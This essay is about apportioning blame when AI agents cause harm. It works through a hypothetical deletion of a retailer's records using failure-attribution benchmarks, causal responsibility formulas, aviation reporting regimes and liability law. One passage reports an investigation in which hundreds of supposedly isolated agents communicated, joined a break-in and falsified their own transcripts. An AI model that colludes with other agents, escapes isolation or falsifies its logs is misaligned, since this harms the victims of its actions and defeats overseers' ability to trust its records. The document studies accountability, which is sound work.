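Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures by 127 systems. In each system, several AI agents took turns working on questions that could require searching the web or reading files. Three experts read the logs and marked the earliest decisive error in each. An error is decisive if correcting it, with no mistakes afterwards, would have turned the failure into a success.

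The experts spent about 84 hours on this, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers, which they had to discuss until they agreed. Often several agents had made mistakes, and which mistake was the most serious could be a matter of opinion.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and tried three methods. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it identified. In the third, a binary search, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. The table averages results over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

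| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right slightly more than half the time, but the best method for identifying the step where the mistake occurred was barely better than guessing. Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents but made it harder to locate one mistake among many steps. In the longest logs, which had about 90 to 130 steps, all three methods almost always failed to find the right step.

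Agents are easier to identify than steps, partly because each agent may act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent if that agent took both the chosen step and the faulty one. The retailer used only one agent, so an investigator would need to know whether it went wrong when it read the request, searched the storage or described the records to the reviewers.

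Methods for tracing failures improved in 2026. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports finding the step responsible for a failure more accurately than methods that ask a language model to reason about the log, and in 79% less time than the fastest of them. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduced EMFA, which follows how an error spreads from one agent to the next. EMFA found the step more accurately than the other methods tested on both parts of Who&When, but it did worse at identifying the agent in some of the longer logs. Every method tested, including EMFA, was still much less accurate at identifying the step than the agent.

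Researchers have also tried to make the right answers more certain. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only those that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure. But a real failure may have several causes, and a method that is good at finding one planted error may not be good at telling them apart. Even in this collection, some runs have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the existence of several valid perspectives on a failure as part of the task.

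Choosing the earliest decisive error is reasonable for someone deciding where to start repairs, but an odd way to assign blame. If the retailer's log began with the engineer's request, that error would probably be the agent's proposal to delete live records, but if the log began earlier, when the platform team set the agent's permissions, it would be those permissions. The reviewers would escape blame in both cases only because they acted last.

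Automated attribution is more trustworthy about patterns than about single cases. Zhang and colleagues' three methods made many mistakes about particular runs, but all three correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error in one system. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, but dismissing a reviewer over one deletion would require much better evidence.

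A real incident can also involve far more agents than these datasets do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had to reconstruct which agents took part. It concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". Some of the agents under investigation had also falsified parts of their own transcripts, so companies should keep logs where agents cannot alter them.

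### Three ways to calculate a share

Suppose the retailer's log is complete and nobody disputes it. It is simplest to start with only the agent and the two reviewers. Approval from either reviewer was enough.

Under the but-for test, an action is a cause of the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, the agent's proposal is a cause but neither reviewer's approval is, so the agent gets all the blame even though the two reviewers' job was to prevent the harm.

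Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility. In their example of an election, if a candidate wins 6–5, any of the six supporters could have changed the result by voting the other way. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single supporter could have, so each is less responsible for the victory.

The formula for a person's responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's action decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one supporter's vote could decide the result, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6.

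In the retailer's case, the agent's proposal was already decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1. Each reviewer's approval would become decisive only if the other reviewer refused. That is one change, so each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

This seems closer to how people judge than the but-for test is. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants judged members of a group playing a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's approach predicted the judgements better than a simple but-for model did. The game had no victims or managers, so the result may not carry over to a serious loss at work.

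The third method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. If the contributors arrive one at a time, each one's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which their arrival completes the set needed for the outcome. The retailer's loss requires the agent and at least one reviewer, and the three contributors can arrive in six orders.

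| Order of arrival | Who completes the set |
|---|---|
| Agent, first reviewer, second reviewer | First reviewer |
| Agent, second reviewer, first reviewer | Second reviewer |
| First reviewer, agent, second reviewer | Agent |
| First reviewer, second reviewer, agent | Agent |
| Second reviewer, agent, first reviewer | Agent |
| Second reviewer, first reviewer, agent | Agent |

The agent completes the set in four of the six orders, and each reviewer completes it in one. The agent's share is therefore 2/3, and each reviewer's is 1/6.

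| Contributor | But-for test | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A cause | 1 | 2/3 |
| First reviewer | Not a cause | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second reviewer | Not a cause | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The Shapley values add up to 1 because they divide a single loss, whereas Chockler and Halpern's numbers add up to 2 because they measure separately how close each contributor came to being decisive. Holding the agent fully responsible does not reduce the reviewers' responsibility, just as two people can each be fully responsible for a crime they could only have committed together.

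Chockler and Halpern's numbers would still differ from the Shapley value if they were scaled down to a total of 1. The agent would have 1/2 and each reviewer 1/4, so each reviewer's share of a $100,000 loss would be $25,000, compared with about $16,700 under the Shapley value. The Shapley value is lower because it averages over every order, and in most of them the reviewer is either too early to complete the set or no longer needed. Chockler and Halpern count only the smallest change that would have made the reviewer decisive.

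The Shapley value suits dividing a bill, because its shares add up to the whole. But if Thompson is right that individual shares of blame need not add up to the harm, Chockler and Halpern's numbers may be a better model of moral responsibility, or at least of its causal part.

All these calculations also treat the approvals as simultaneous. If the log showed that the agent began deleting as soon as the first reviewer approved, the second approval would have come too late to contribute. A difference of a few seconds could therefore determine whether the second reviewer counts as a contributor, even though both reviewers made the same mistake.

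### How the shares change with the description

The results also depend on how the company designed its approval step and on whom the investigator includes. The next table shows the effect of changing one detail at a time.

| Version of the case | Agent's Shapley value | Each reviewer's Shapley value | Each reviewer's responsibility under Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, one approval needed | 67% | 17% | 1/2 |
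| Two reviewers, both approvals needed | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| Three reviewers all approve, one approval needed | 75% | 8% | 1/3 |
| Two reviewers, one approval needed, platform team included | 42% | 8% | 1/2 |

If the retailer had needed both approvals, each reviewer's Shapley value would double, because either of them could have stopped the deletion alone. That seems fair, since under the rule the retailer actually used, one reviewer could refuse and still fail to prevent the loss. Adding a third reviewer under that same rule would further reduce each reviewer's power to stop a deletion, even though the company would be paying for more checking.

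The last row is more troubling. Including the platform team, which gets 42%, halves each reviewer's Shapley value, although the reviewers did nothing differently. Splitting the agent into one program that plans and another that carries out the plan would have the same effect. Each program would get 42%, so the software's combined share would rise from 67% to 83%. Carro and Lagnado's participants reacted similarly to such a split, blaming the user less. Chockler and Halpern's method avoids this problem, since adding another necessary contributor does not move the reviewers further from being decisive.

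Somebody must also take over the agent's share. If the calculation includes only the agent and the reviewers, and the investigator scales up the remaining shares in proportion, each reviewer ends up with half of the loss. If the calculation also includes the platform team, that team ends up with 71% and each reviewer with 14%. An investigator who starts with the people in the approval log and forgets about the permissions would therefore put all the blame on the reviewers, even though the calculation would seem neutral.

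### How much a reviewer adds to an automated decision

The formulas so far deal with one event. Another kind of measure estimates the human's usual effect across many decisions. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) defines measured responsibility as the average share of the outcomes that comes from the human's unique contribution.

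They calculate this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If someone knows nothing about a decision with two equally likely results, the entropy is one bit. If they can already predict the result with certainty, it is zero. The human's share is the uncertainty about the final outcome that remains once the system's part is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

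human share = H(outcome | system) / H(outcome)

Suppose an agent recommends deleting half of a large set of files and keeping the rest, and a reviewer makes the final decision on each file. If the reviewer always agrees, the outcome can be predicted from the recommendation, so no uncertainty remains and the reviewer's share is zero. If the reviewer decides independently of the agent, the reviewer's share is 100%.

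Now suppose the reviewer overrules 1% of recommendations, equally often in each direction. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.08 bits out of 1, so the reviewer's share is about 8%. If the reviewer overrules 10%, the share is about 47%. The share is larger than the percentage overruled because even occasional overruling makes every outcome harder to predict.

A reviewer who nearly always agrees therefore has little causal responsibility in this sense, whatever their job title. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) recommends the measure as an extra tool for comparing designs and making policy about human responsibility. If the retailer applied the measure and found that its reviewers' share was close to zero over the past year, its managers should not describe the approval step as meaningful human control without further evidence.

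A low share does not show whether the reviewers were at fault. They would get the same score whether they checked every request and agreed because the agent was right, or approved everything without looking. A reviewer who refused requests at random would score higher, because the formula measures influence regardless of whether it did any good.

A reviewer also cannot use a low average share as an excuse for a particular mistake. A lifeguard who has never had to rescue anyone has had little effect on who drowned, but that would not excuse sleeping through an emergency. The reviewer has a better excuse if the share is low because of how the company set up the job, for example if the approval screen showed only the agent's conclusion and the reviewer had no other information to act on.

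The measure also leaves out some things that mattered at the retailer. The 2018 paper leaves the effects of time, such as how long a decision takes, to future work. It reports an encouraging first empirical test, in which the model predicted how much responsibility users actually took on. But *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a demonstration of the model, describes itself as an initial step and does not cover more complex automation. An agent that plans a long task and asks for approval only at the end is much more complex than a simple alarm that a person can accept or ignore.

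### Duties, knowledge and omissions

People with the same causal share can deserve very different treatment. If the first reviewer approved the deletion out of spite and the second had been shown a false description of the records, each would still have a Shapley value of 1/6. The calculation leaves out the reviewers' duties, so it cannot reflect that the first betrayed a duty the second tried to perform.

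Chockler and Halpern make some allowance for what people knew by defining a person's degree of blame as their expected degree of responsibility, given what they believed. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the records are live and expects the other reviewer to approve. Approving harmless deletions causes no loss, so the reviewer's degree of blame is 10% of 1/2, or 0.05. If the request had clearly labelled the records as live, the degree of blame would be 1/2.

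This is a sensible way to include knowledge, but someone still has to decide whose estimate to use. A reviewer who never read the request might have believed there was no risk, and would then deserve no blame under the formula. It would be fairer to use the estimate a careful reviewer would have made. To work that out, an investigator needs the copy of the approval screen, some idea of how often the agent had been wrong before, and a view about how careful a reviewer ought to be when managers want the work done quickly. The first two could come from a log, but the third is a judgement about duty.

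The speed target raises a similar problem. A log can't show what would have happened under a different target. The retailer could run test requests at several speeds to get a rough probability for reviewers in general, but it would still not know what these two reviewers would have done that day.

Omissions cause the most difficulty. Suppose the retailer had no backup of the deleted records. A backup would have prevented the loss, so its absence passes the but-for test. But everyone at the company failed to make one. If the calculation included 500 employees who could have done so, Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each a responsibility of 1. The Shapley value would divide the loss among so many people that the agent's share would fall from 67% to about 0.2%.

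Neither answer is useful, even though the arithmetic is correct. People normally count an omission as a cause only when someone had a duty to act or others could reasonably have expected them to. The retailer would have to decide whose job the backup was before it could put the right person into the formula, and that would be much easier if it had written this down before the records disappeared.

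## Could credit procedures be used to apportion accountability for harm?

Writers and researchers record their parts in a shared work before anyone knows how it will turn out. If the retailer had done the same, it would know whose job the backup was. Other ideas from credit procedures could also help after a loss, mostly in establishing what people did. They are less useful for deciding how much of the loss each person should answer for, because someone can contribute a great deal to a disaster without being at fault.

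### What could carry over

| Part of a credit procedure | How the retailer could use it |
|---|---|
| A dated record made before any dispute | Save each request, permission and approval as it happens |
| A hearing on the record | Settle what the reviewers saw before anyone argues about fault |
| Expert peers who do not know the parties | Ask engineers from other companies to judge "Reviewer A" and "Reviewer B" |
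| Published thresholds | Announce in advance how large a share of responsibility must be before it has consequences |
| A guaranteed minimum share | Make the company that deploys an agent bear at least a fixed part of any loss |
| A named guarantor | Name one manager who answers for the whole workflow |

The WGA also expects writers who doubt that a script was a team effort to object while the work is going on, not months later in a credit dispute. The retailer could similarly let reviewers record an objection to the speed target on the day they receive it. Such an objection would be more believable than one made after the loss, and managers could not claim nobody had warned them.

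The guild's arbiters also read drafts by writers who want no credit, because they could not otherwise tell what a later writer had added. An inquiry at the retailer should likewise examine the platform team's permissions, even if nobody has accused that team.

Anonymity would work less well. Arbiters can judge a script without knowing who wrote it, but a panel judging the manager who set the speed target could hardly avoid learning that person's role. Hiding names would still help keep the panel from trusting people with good reputations too readily, as readers may have done with the eminent scientists whose careers survived retractions.

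### Evidence that nobody wants to hand over

Writers who want credit have good reason to submit their drafts. The WGA lets them choose which of their drafts the arbiters will read, since a writer who leaves out good material mainly hurts their own case. But people who fear blame have reason to withhold evidence. A reviewer might not mention approving requests unread all week, and a manager might not mention the email that set the target.

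An automatic log solves part of this problem because it is kept whether or not anyone wants a record. Investigators would still need people to tell them what is missing from it, and aviation authorities have long experience of persuading people to do that.

In August 2001, Denmark introduced a reporting system for events that might have affected flight safety. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, explains the rules. Failing to report such an event was illegal, but the authorities could not disclose the reports or prosecute people on the basis of what they had reported. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%, and in 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds. Many were about aircraft or vehicles that might have strayed onto a runway,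 so the authority and the companies involved took action.

The Netherlands had the opposite experience. In 1998, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned take-off in poor visibility when they saw another plane being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon reports in *Flight International* that controllers then filed half as many incident reports.

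Neither case is conclusive. Denmark made reporting compulsory and safe at the same time, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed to the rise. The Dutch figure comes from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, which was arguing for laws to protect controllers. But the two cases support the same conclusion, and *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, a study of how organisations learn from incidents, says that willingness to report rose greatly in every system that switched to confidentiality.

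Denmark's protection covered only events that had not led to an accident or a formally defined incident, so it was a way of learning from near misses. It would suit a reviewer at the retailer who almost approved a bad deletion and wanted to warn the company that one minute was too short. Confidentiality is harder to promise when a caterer has lost $100,000 and wants to know why.

### Separate inquiries for safety and blame

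American aviation investigators separate the question of what happened in an accident from the question of who is to blame. Under *Nature of investigation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations are "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties", and the board does not conduct them to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. *Investigative hearings*, in the same code, applies this rule when witnesses testify. Courts, employers and licensing authorities deal with blame separately.

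Like the guild's hearing on the record, the NTSB's hearing comes before the judgment. But the guild's hearing prepares for a decision about credit, whereas the NTSB's is meant to prevent future accidents. An engineer who admits a mistake to a safety investigator has at least some reason to think the admission will lead to a better design.

The separation between investigation and blame is incomplete because people outside the investigation can read its conclusions, and they could easily take "probable cause" to mean "person at fault". The NTSB did not set out to blame Rafaela Vasquez for the Uber crash, but it named her inattention as the probable cause, and she was the only person prosecutors charged.

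The retailer could separate the two in the same way by holding two inquiries. A safety inquiry would interview everyone in confidence and recommend changes, while a panel dividing responsibility would use only the logs, documents and anything people chose to tell it. The panel would therefore know less, and might never learn that a manager had told the reviewers in person to approve everything, unless the reviewers volunteered this in their own defence. That seems acceptable if the safety inquiry learns enough to prevent the next deletion. Aviation organisations generally withhold such protection from wilful violations, and the retailer should withhold it from anyone who deliberately destroyed records.

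### Safeguards that nobody built

The guild's arbiters can work backwards from the final script. The retailer has no such document, because much of what went wrong was that nobody had made a backup or stopped the agent from deleting live records. A contribution statement lists what people did, so it would leave out the person who should have built a safeguard and didn't.

Written duties would also help. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* proposes that, before an agent goes into use, each party draw up a "responsibility envelope" listing that party's obligations and when it must intervene. A panel could then compare the list with what happened, much as arbiters compare drafts with the final script. If the list did not mention backups, the panel could question whoever had approved it.

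When a safeguard goes unlisted because nobody thought of it, the deployer should usually be held responsible, since it chose to use the agent and was in a position to look for hazards. An employee should not be held responsible merely because the safeguard seems obvious after the loss.

### Victims, peers and workers without a union

Setting a minimum share for being named makes sense when too many names would make a credit worthless, but using such a threshold for liability could leave a victim undercompensated. Suppose a deployer is 60% at fault for a $100,000 loss, and eight small companies that supplied parts of the agent are each 5% at fault. If a procedure ignored every share below 10%, and each remaining party paid only its own share, the victim would receive $60,000. A threshold is safe only if the victim has already been fully compensated or the remaining parties take over the missing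 shares. It can then be used for other decisions, such as whether a company may discipline an employee.

Victims would also have reason to distrust a panel of peers. Screenwriters judge other screenwriters under a procedure that the writers and studios have all agreed to. The caterer has not agreed to any such procedure, and may suspect that engineers who approve prompts without reading them will forgive a reviewer for doing the same. But engineers are the people most likely to know whether anyone could have read the request in a minute. The panel could include them along with someone who represents customers, and the caterer would have to remain free to sue.

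The guild's contract is harder to replace. Studios accept the guild's decisions because they have signed an agreement with a union whose members can strike. Most workers have no such agreement, so their employer could promise to respect a panel's findings and then dismiss a reviewer anyway. An insurer could make using a panel a condition of cover, or a legislature could make the panel's decisions binding. Without a measure like these, the retailer's staff would be relying on the company's goodwill.

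### Should one person answer for everything?

The simplest alternative is to make one person answer for the whole result, as journals and the Linux kernel's developers largely do. The victim or reader then knows whom to ask, and nobody has to calculate shares of blame. This works fairly well when the person can check the work and refuse to release it, as the minimum spanning tree proof's three authors could.

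An agent that takes many actions an hour gives its operator no comparable opportunity. If the retailer made the engineer answer for every deletion, it would be blaming someone who had not set the permissions or approved the request. The engineer probably could not repay the caterer either.

The other extreme is to hold the organisation responsible for everything. It can usually pay compensation, and it can change the permissions, the targets and the approval screen. English law already goes some way towards this in hospitals. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes an example from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that issued a statement on AI and private law in 2026. In the example, an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, cannot escape liability to a patient for a defective AI diagnostic tool by blaming the tool's developer, but it can seek a contribution from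 them.

This is a good model because the patient does not have to wait while two organisations argue, but it depends on a special duty that the hospital cannot pass on. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* advises that an organisation is generally not vicariously liable for harm caused by an AI tool it uses. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which discusses the taskforce's earlier draft, adds that if nobody was negligent or promised a particular result, the loss usually stays with whoever suffered it. The main exception is certain harm from defective physical products. Making every organisation answer for its agents would therefore require new law in England.

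Lawyers disagree about whether England needs it. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce considers the common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* reports that a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against harm from AI assistants. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a court may have the principles it needs to decide a case that few victims could afford to bring.

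Holding an organisation responsible also doesn't settle who inside it was responsible. If the retailer pays the caterer and asks nothing further, the platform team may give the next agent the same permissions. A careless executive could also escape blame because the company takes it, as Thompson feared when he rejected blaming organisations as a whole.

### Shares that follow contribution

The remaining option is to divide responsibility according to what each party contributed. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024) develop such an approach for credit, called collective-centered creation, in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*. They reject the search for a single creator. The user, the AI system, its developers and the people whose work trained it may all have contributed to a picture or a text, and each can have a stronger or weaker claim to credit.

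To compare claims, they consider several features of each contribution:

- whether it made a difference, and whether someone else could easily have supplied it
- how much control the contributor had over the result
- how original the contribution was
- how much time and effort it took
- whether the contributor led the work and acted independently
- how directly the contribution shaped this particular result

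In an example from Khosrowi and colleagues, Jake types "cat on a mat" into an image generator and is happy with whatever he gets. Jill, an experienced artist, wants a polluted ocean in the palm of a hand. She starts from her own sketch and refines her instructions until the picture matches what she had in mind. Khosrowi and colleagues think the generator deserves more credit than Jake but less than Jill.

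Their account of control would also be useful in cases of harm. People have control if they could have changed the result, even if they never needed to. By this standard, the retailer's reviewers had some control over the deletion because they could refuse requests, even if they almost never did.

However, a lack of effort weakens Jake's claim to credit, whereas a reviewer who made no effort to read the request deserves more blame. Directness causes a similar difficulty. Khosrowi and colleagues give all the other features less weight when a contribution was indirect, which is why developers rarely count as creators of a particular picture. Applied to the deletion, that discount would shift blame from the managers and the platform team, who acted long before it, to the reviewers who approved it, which would recreate the moral crumple zone.

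Khosrowi and colleagues treat responsibility separately from credit. They hold developers responsible for a system's general tendencies, such as producing toxic images, even when the developers deserve no credit for any single image. If a user's harmless request produced racist stereotypes, they would find it implausible to hold the user responsible. They also warn that calling AI a mere tool can shift too much responsibility onto users.

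The framework is not intended to give final verdicts or a formula for dividing credit. It also allows the AI system a share of the credit, which does no harm when the work is a picture of a cat, but assigning the AI a share of the blame could reduce a victim's compensation.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* applies contribution records directly to harm, and it does offer a formula. A party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if that party's decisions had been absent or harmless:

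contribution = P(harm with the party's decisions) − P(harm without them)

The party's share of responsibility is proportional to this number, but only if a reasonably informed person in its position should have foreseen the harm. A company therefore cannot escape responsibility by failing to test its product and then pleading ignorance. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards, monitoring or compensation.

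The foreseeability condition improves on purely causal formulas, but like the but-for test, the formula gives each of the retailer's reviewers a contribution of zero, because either approval was enough. The proposal bars parties from using a system's complexity to evade responsibility, but this rule applies only to people with a contribution above zero. It is also unclear who would pay the leftover share if no institution had accepted a duty to do so.

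The worked example in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* assigns responsibility but gives no numbers. In the example, a monitor watching an agent navigate websites flags a badly aimed search and a detour to an outside search engine as warning signs. The paper traces the search to a skill developer who had set no limits on what the agent could look up, and the detour to a platform operator who had not restricted where it could go. It also assigns responsibility to the agent's developer, for not testing how the parts worked together, and almost none to the user.

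These assignments are reasonable, but they come from judgments about who should have set which limits. The monitor's 51% figure for the badly aimed search was an estimate of the risk that the task would fail, not a share of blame. Percentages of blame would also depend on the weights the parties had agreed to give different duties, such as following technical standards or meeting regulations. According to the proposal, the parties will disagree, but written weights at least make the disagreement visible. This is an advantage over a jury that never explains its percentages, although a powerful company might write the weights to suit itself.

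### When several companies build the system

The retailer could divide responsibility among its own staff with some confidence because it knows who they are, but it knows much less about the companies behind its agent. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) lists data providers, model developers, application developers, integrators and deployers, and notes that it may be hard to determine which of them controlled or influenced a particular output. The firm considers existing contract law adequate for AI and sees the practical challenge as writing contracts that allocate responsibility clearly.

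In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) suggests that regulators assigning duties along an AI supply chain should consider what information each company can provide, which company has the best incentives to deal with a risk, which can deal with it most effectively, and what contracts can and cannot settle.

The answers depend on how the companies supply the system. When a deployer sends requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers, only the developer can change the model, and it may also be able to monitor how customers use it. But the deployer knows what the system is for and who could get hurt. Brown cites a letter about the EU's AI Act in which European civil society groups argued that moving every obligation to companies further down the chain would make systems less safe, because those companies often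 lack the skills and access to fix them. The groups still thought deployers were best placed to arrange human oversight.

Courts have used similar reasoning for over a century. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that Buick should have tested the parts of a car before selling it. Neither the buyer nor the local dealer knew much about how the company made its cars. A deployer that cannot inspect a model is in much the same position as the dealer, but it can usually see and change the model's permissions.

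Brown also shows why contribution records alone may not make anyone act. The 27 AI practitioners interviewed in a study he cites consistently acknowledged harms but thought dealing with them was somebody else's job. An accurate record of their work would list what each person did but would not make anyone responsible for the harm. Brown wants companies to be able to report faults back up the chain to whoever can fix them. If other customers of the retailer's developer had reported dangerous default permissions, the developer could have corrected them before the deletion.

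Contracts can require such reports, but small deployers often have to accept a large supplier's terms. European legislation has not solved this problem. Mozilla (2025) notes that businesses and consumers still face fragmented rules across 27 countries after the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, although the new Product Liability Directive covers some harm to individuals.

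### An illustration: the deleted records

No single position seems adequate. The organisation should answer to the victim because it can pay, and contribution to the harm should matter afterwards because someone has to prevent the next loss. The following procedure combines the two. It is invented for illustration, and all its percentages are assumptions.

Suppose the retailer and the agent's developer agreed to the procedure in their contract, and the retailer promised its staff to follow it. The engineer and both reviewers are employees. The caterer lost $100,000 but accepts a 10% reduction in compensation for ignoring the reminder to keep copies. If the caterer had disputed the reduction, a court would have had to decide, because the caterer never agreed to the panel's authority.

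1. **Preserve the record.** Within a day, both companies send their logs, the permissions and a copy of the approval screen to an outside custodian. They also save the version of the agent that deleted the records, since later updates could change how it behaves. Brown cites research that considers such a snapshot the most important accountability mechanism for AI systems.
2. **Pay the caterer.** The retailer pays the full $90,000 immediately, and claims the developer's part later.
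3. **Hold a confidential safety inquiry.** Everyone involved explains what happened, and the retailer may not use their statements to discipline them.
4. **Settle the facts.** At a hearing, both companies and the employees correct the record. They establish what the request showed, who set the permissions and what written duties each person had.
5. **Divide responsibility.** Two engineers from other companies and a representative of business customers judge the case without learning the employees' names. They publish their reasons.

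The panel must set the deployer's total share at 25% or more, because the deployer chose to use the agent. It may not give any individual a share larger than what that person had the authority to prevent. The retailer may discipline an employee only if that employee's final share is above 10%.

The panel begins with estimates based on each party's duties, then applies the limits.

| Party | First estimate | Final share | Payment |
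|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | 20% | $18,000 |
| Platform team | 25% | 25% | None |
| Managers who set the speed target | 15% | 15% | None |
| First reviewer | 15% | 5% | None |
| Second reviewer | 15% | 5% | None |
| Engineer | 0% | 0% | None |
| Retailer as an organisation | 10% | 30% | $72,000 |

The developer's share is for its unsafe default permissions, and the platform team's is for leaving them in place. The engineer made a sensible request and had no authority over the defaults or the decision to keep them. The retailer's initial 10% is for the lack of a backup, which nobody had a duty to make.

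Each of the two reviewers starts with 15% for approving the request unread. But one refusal would not have stopped the deletion, because the retailer required only one approval. A reviewer who noticed the problem could only have refused and warned the other, and the panel decides that this justifies a share of no more than 5%. The 20 points removed from the reviewers go to the retailer, which set the approval rule, rather than to another employee.

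The cap limits how much of the loss the panel can attribute to the reviewers, but the panel can still record that neither read the request. The reviewers might need training, and the retailer would have good reason to require both approvals in future. It would then have to reconsider the cap, because either reviewer could stop a deletion alone.

The retailer's minimum share makes no difference here, because the retailer and its staff already bear 80% between them. It would matter if the platform team had set narrow permissions and a fault in the agent had bypassed them. The panel might then assign 90% to the developer, but the retailer would still bear 25%, or $22,500. This is hard on a careful deployer, but the minimum is worth accepting because a company with some of its own money at risk will choose and monitor its agents more carefully. A small shop that can do neither should probably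 have a lower minimum.

The guarantor, here the retailer's director of operations, explains the findings to the caterer and must report whether the company has changed its permissions and speed target. Doing this does not make the director accountable for anyone else's share.

### Where the procedure would still fail

The employer still controls most of the record. The outside custodian can protect only what it receives, and the retailer could leave out the email that set the speed target. Aviation investigators have more power. A company that helps with an NTSB investigation may not withhold relevant information, and the board can remove it from the investigation for misconduct. A panel that exists only by contract could at most presume the worst about a missing document and raise the retailer's share. To do that, it would need to know the document was missing, and a reviewer might be afraid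 to tell it.

The guarantor may also lack the power to stop the work. A scientist who distrusts a colleague's data can refuse to submit the paper, but an agent's work may have no such checkpoint, and the agent may keep acting while people discuss it. If the director of operations needed the chief executive's permission to suspend the agent, naming the director as guarantor would only give people someone more senior to blame. The procedure's limit on individual shares should then protect the director, and the panel should ask who had kept the power to suspend the agent.

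The developer may refuse to take part. If its standard terms capped its liability at $100, as some consumer terms do, the retailer could have to pay $89,900 of the caterer's compensation instead of $72,000. The caterer would still be paid unless the retailer went bankrupt first. Compulsory insurance would protect victims better than any method of dividing responsibility.

Cost is another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues' experts worked slowly even without holding hearings or considering anyone's duties. A panel of three outsiders might easily cost more than a small loss, so companies would probably reserve panels for serious harm and repeated failures.

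The promise of confidentiality would be weakest in the most serious cases, though. The retailer can promise not to discipline people for what they tell the safety inquiry, but it cannot promise that a prosecutor or a court will never demand the interview notes. Employees who knew the notes could be demanded might say very little after a death, when their accounts would be most needed. Denmark had to change its aviation law before it could protect people who reported.
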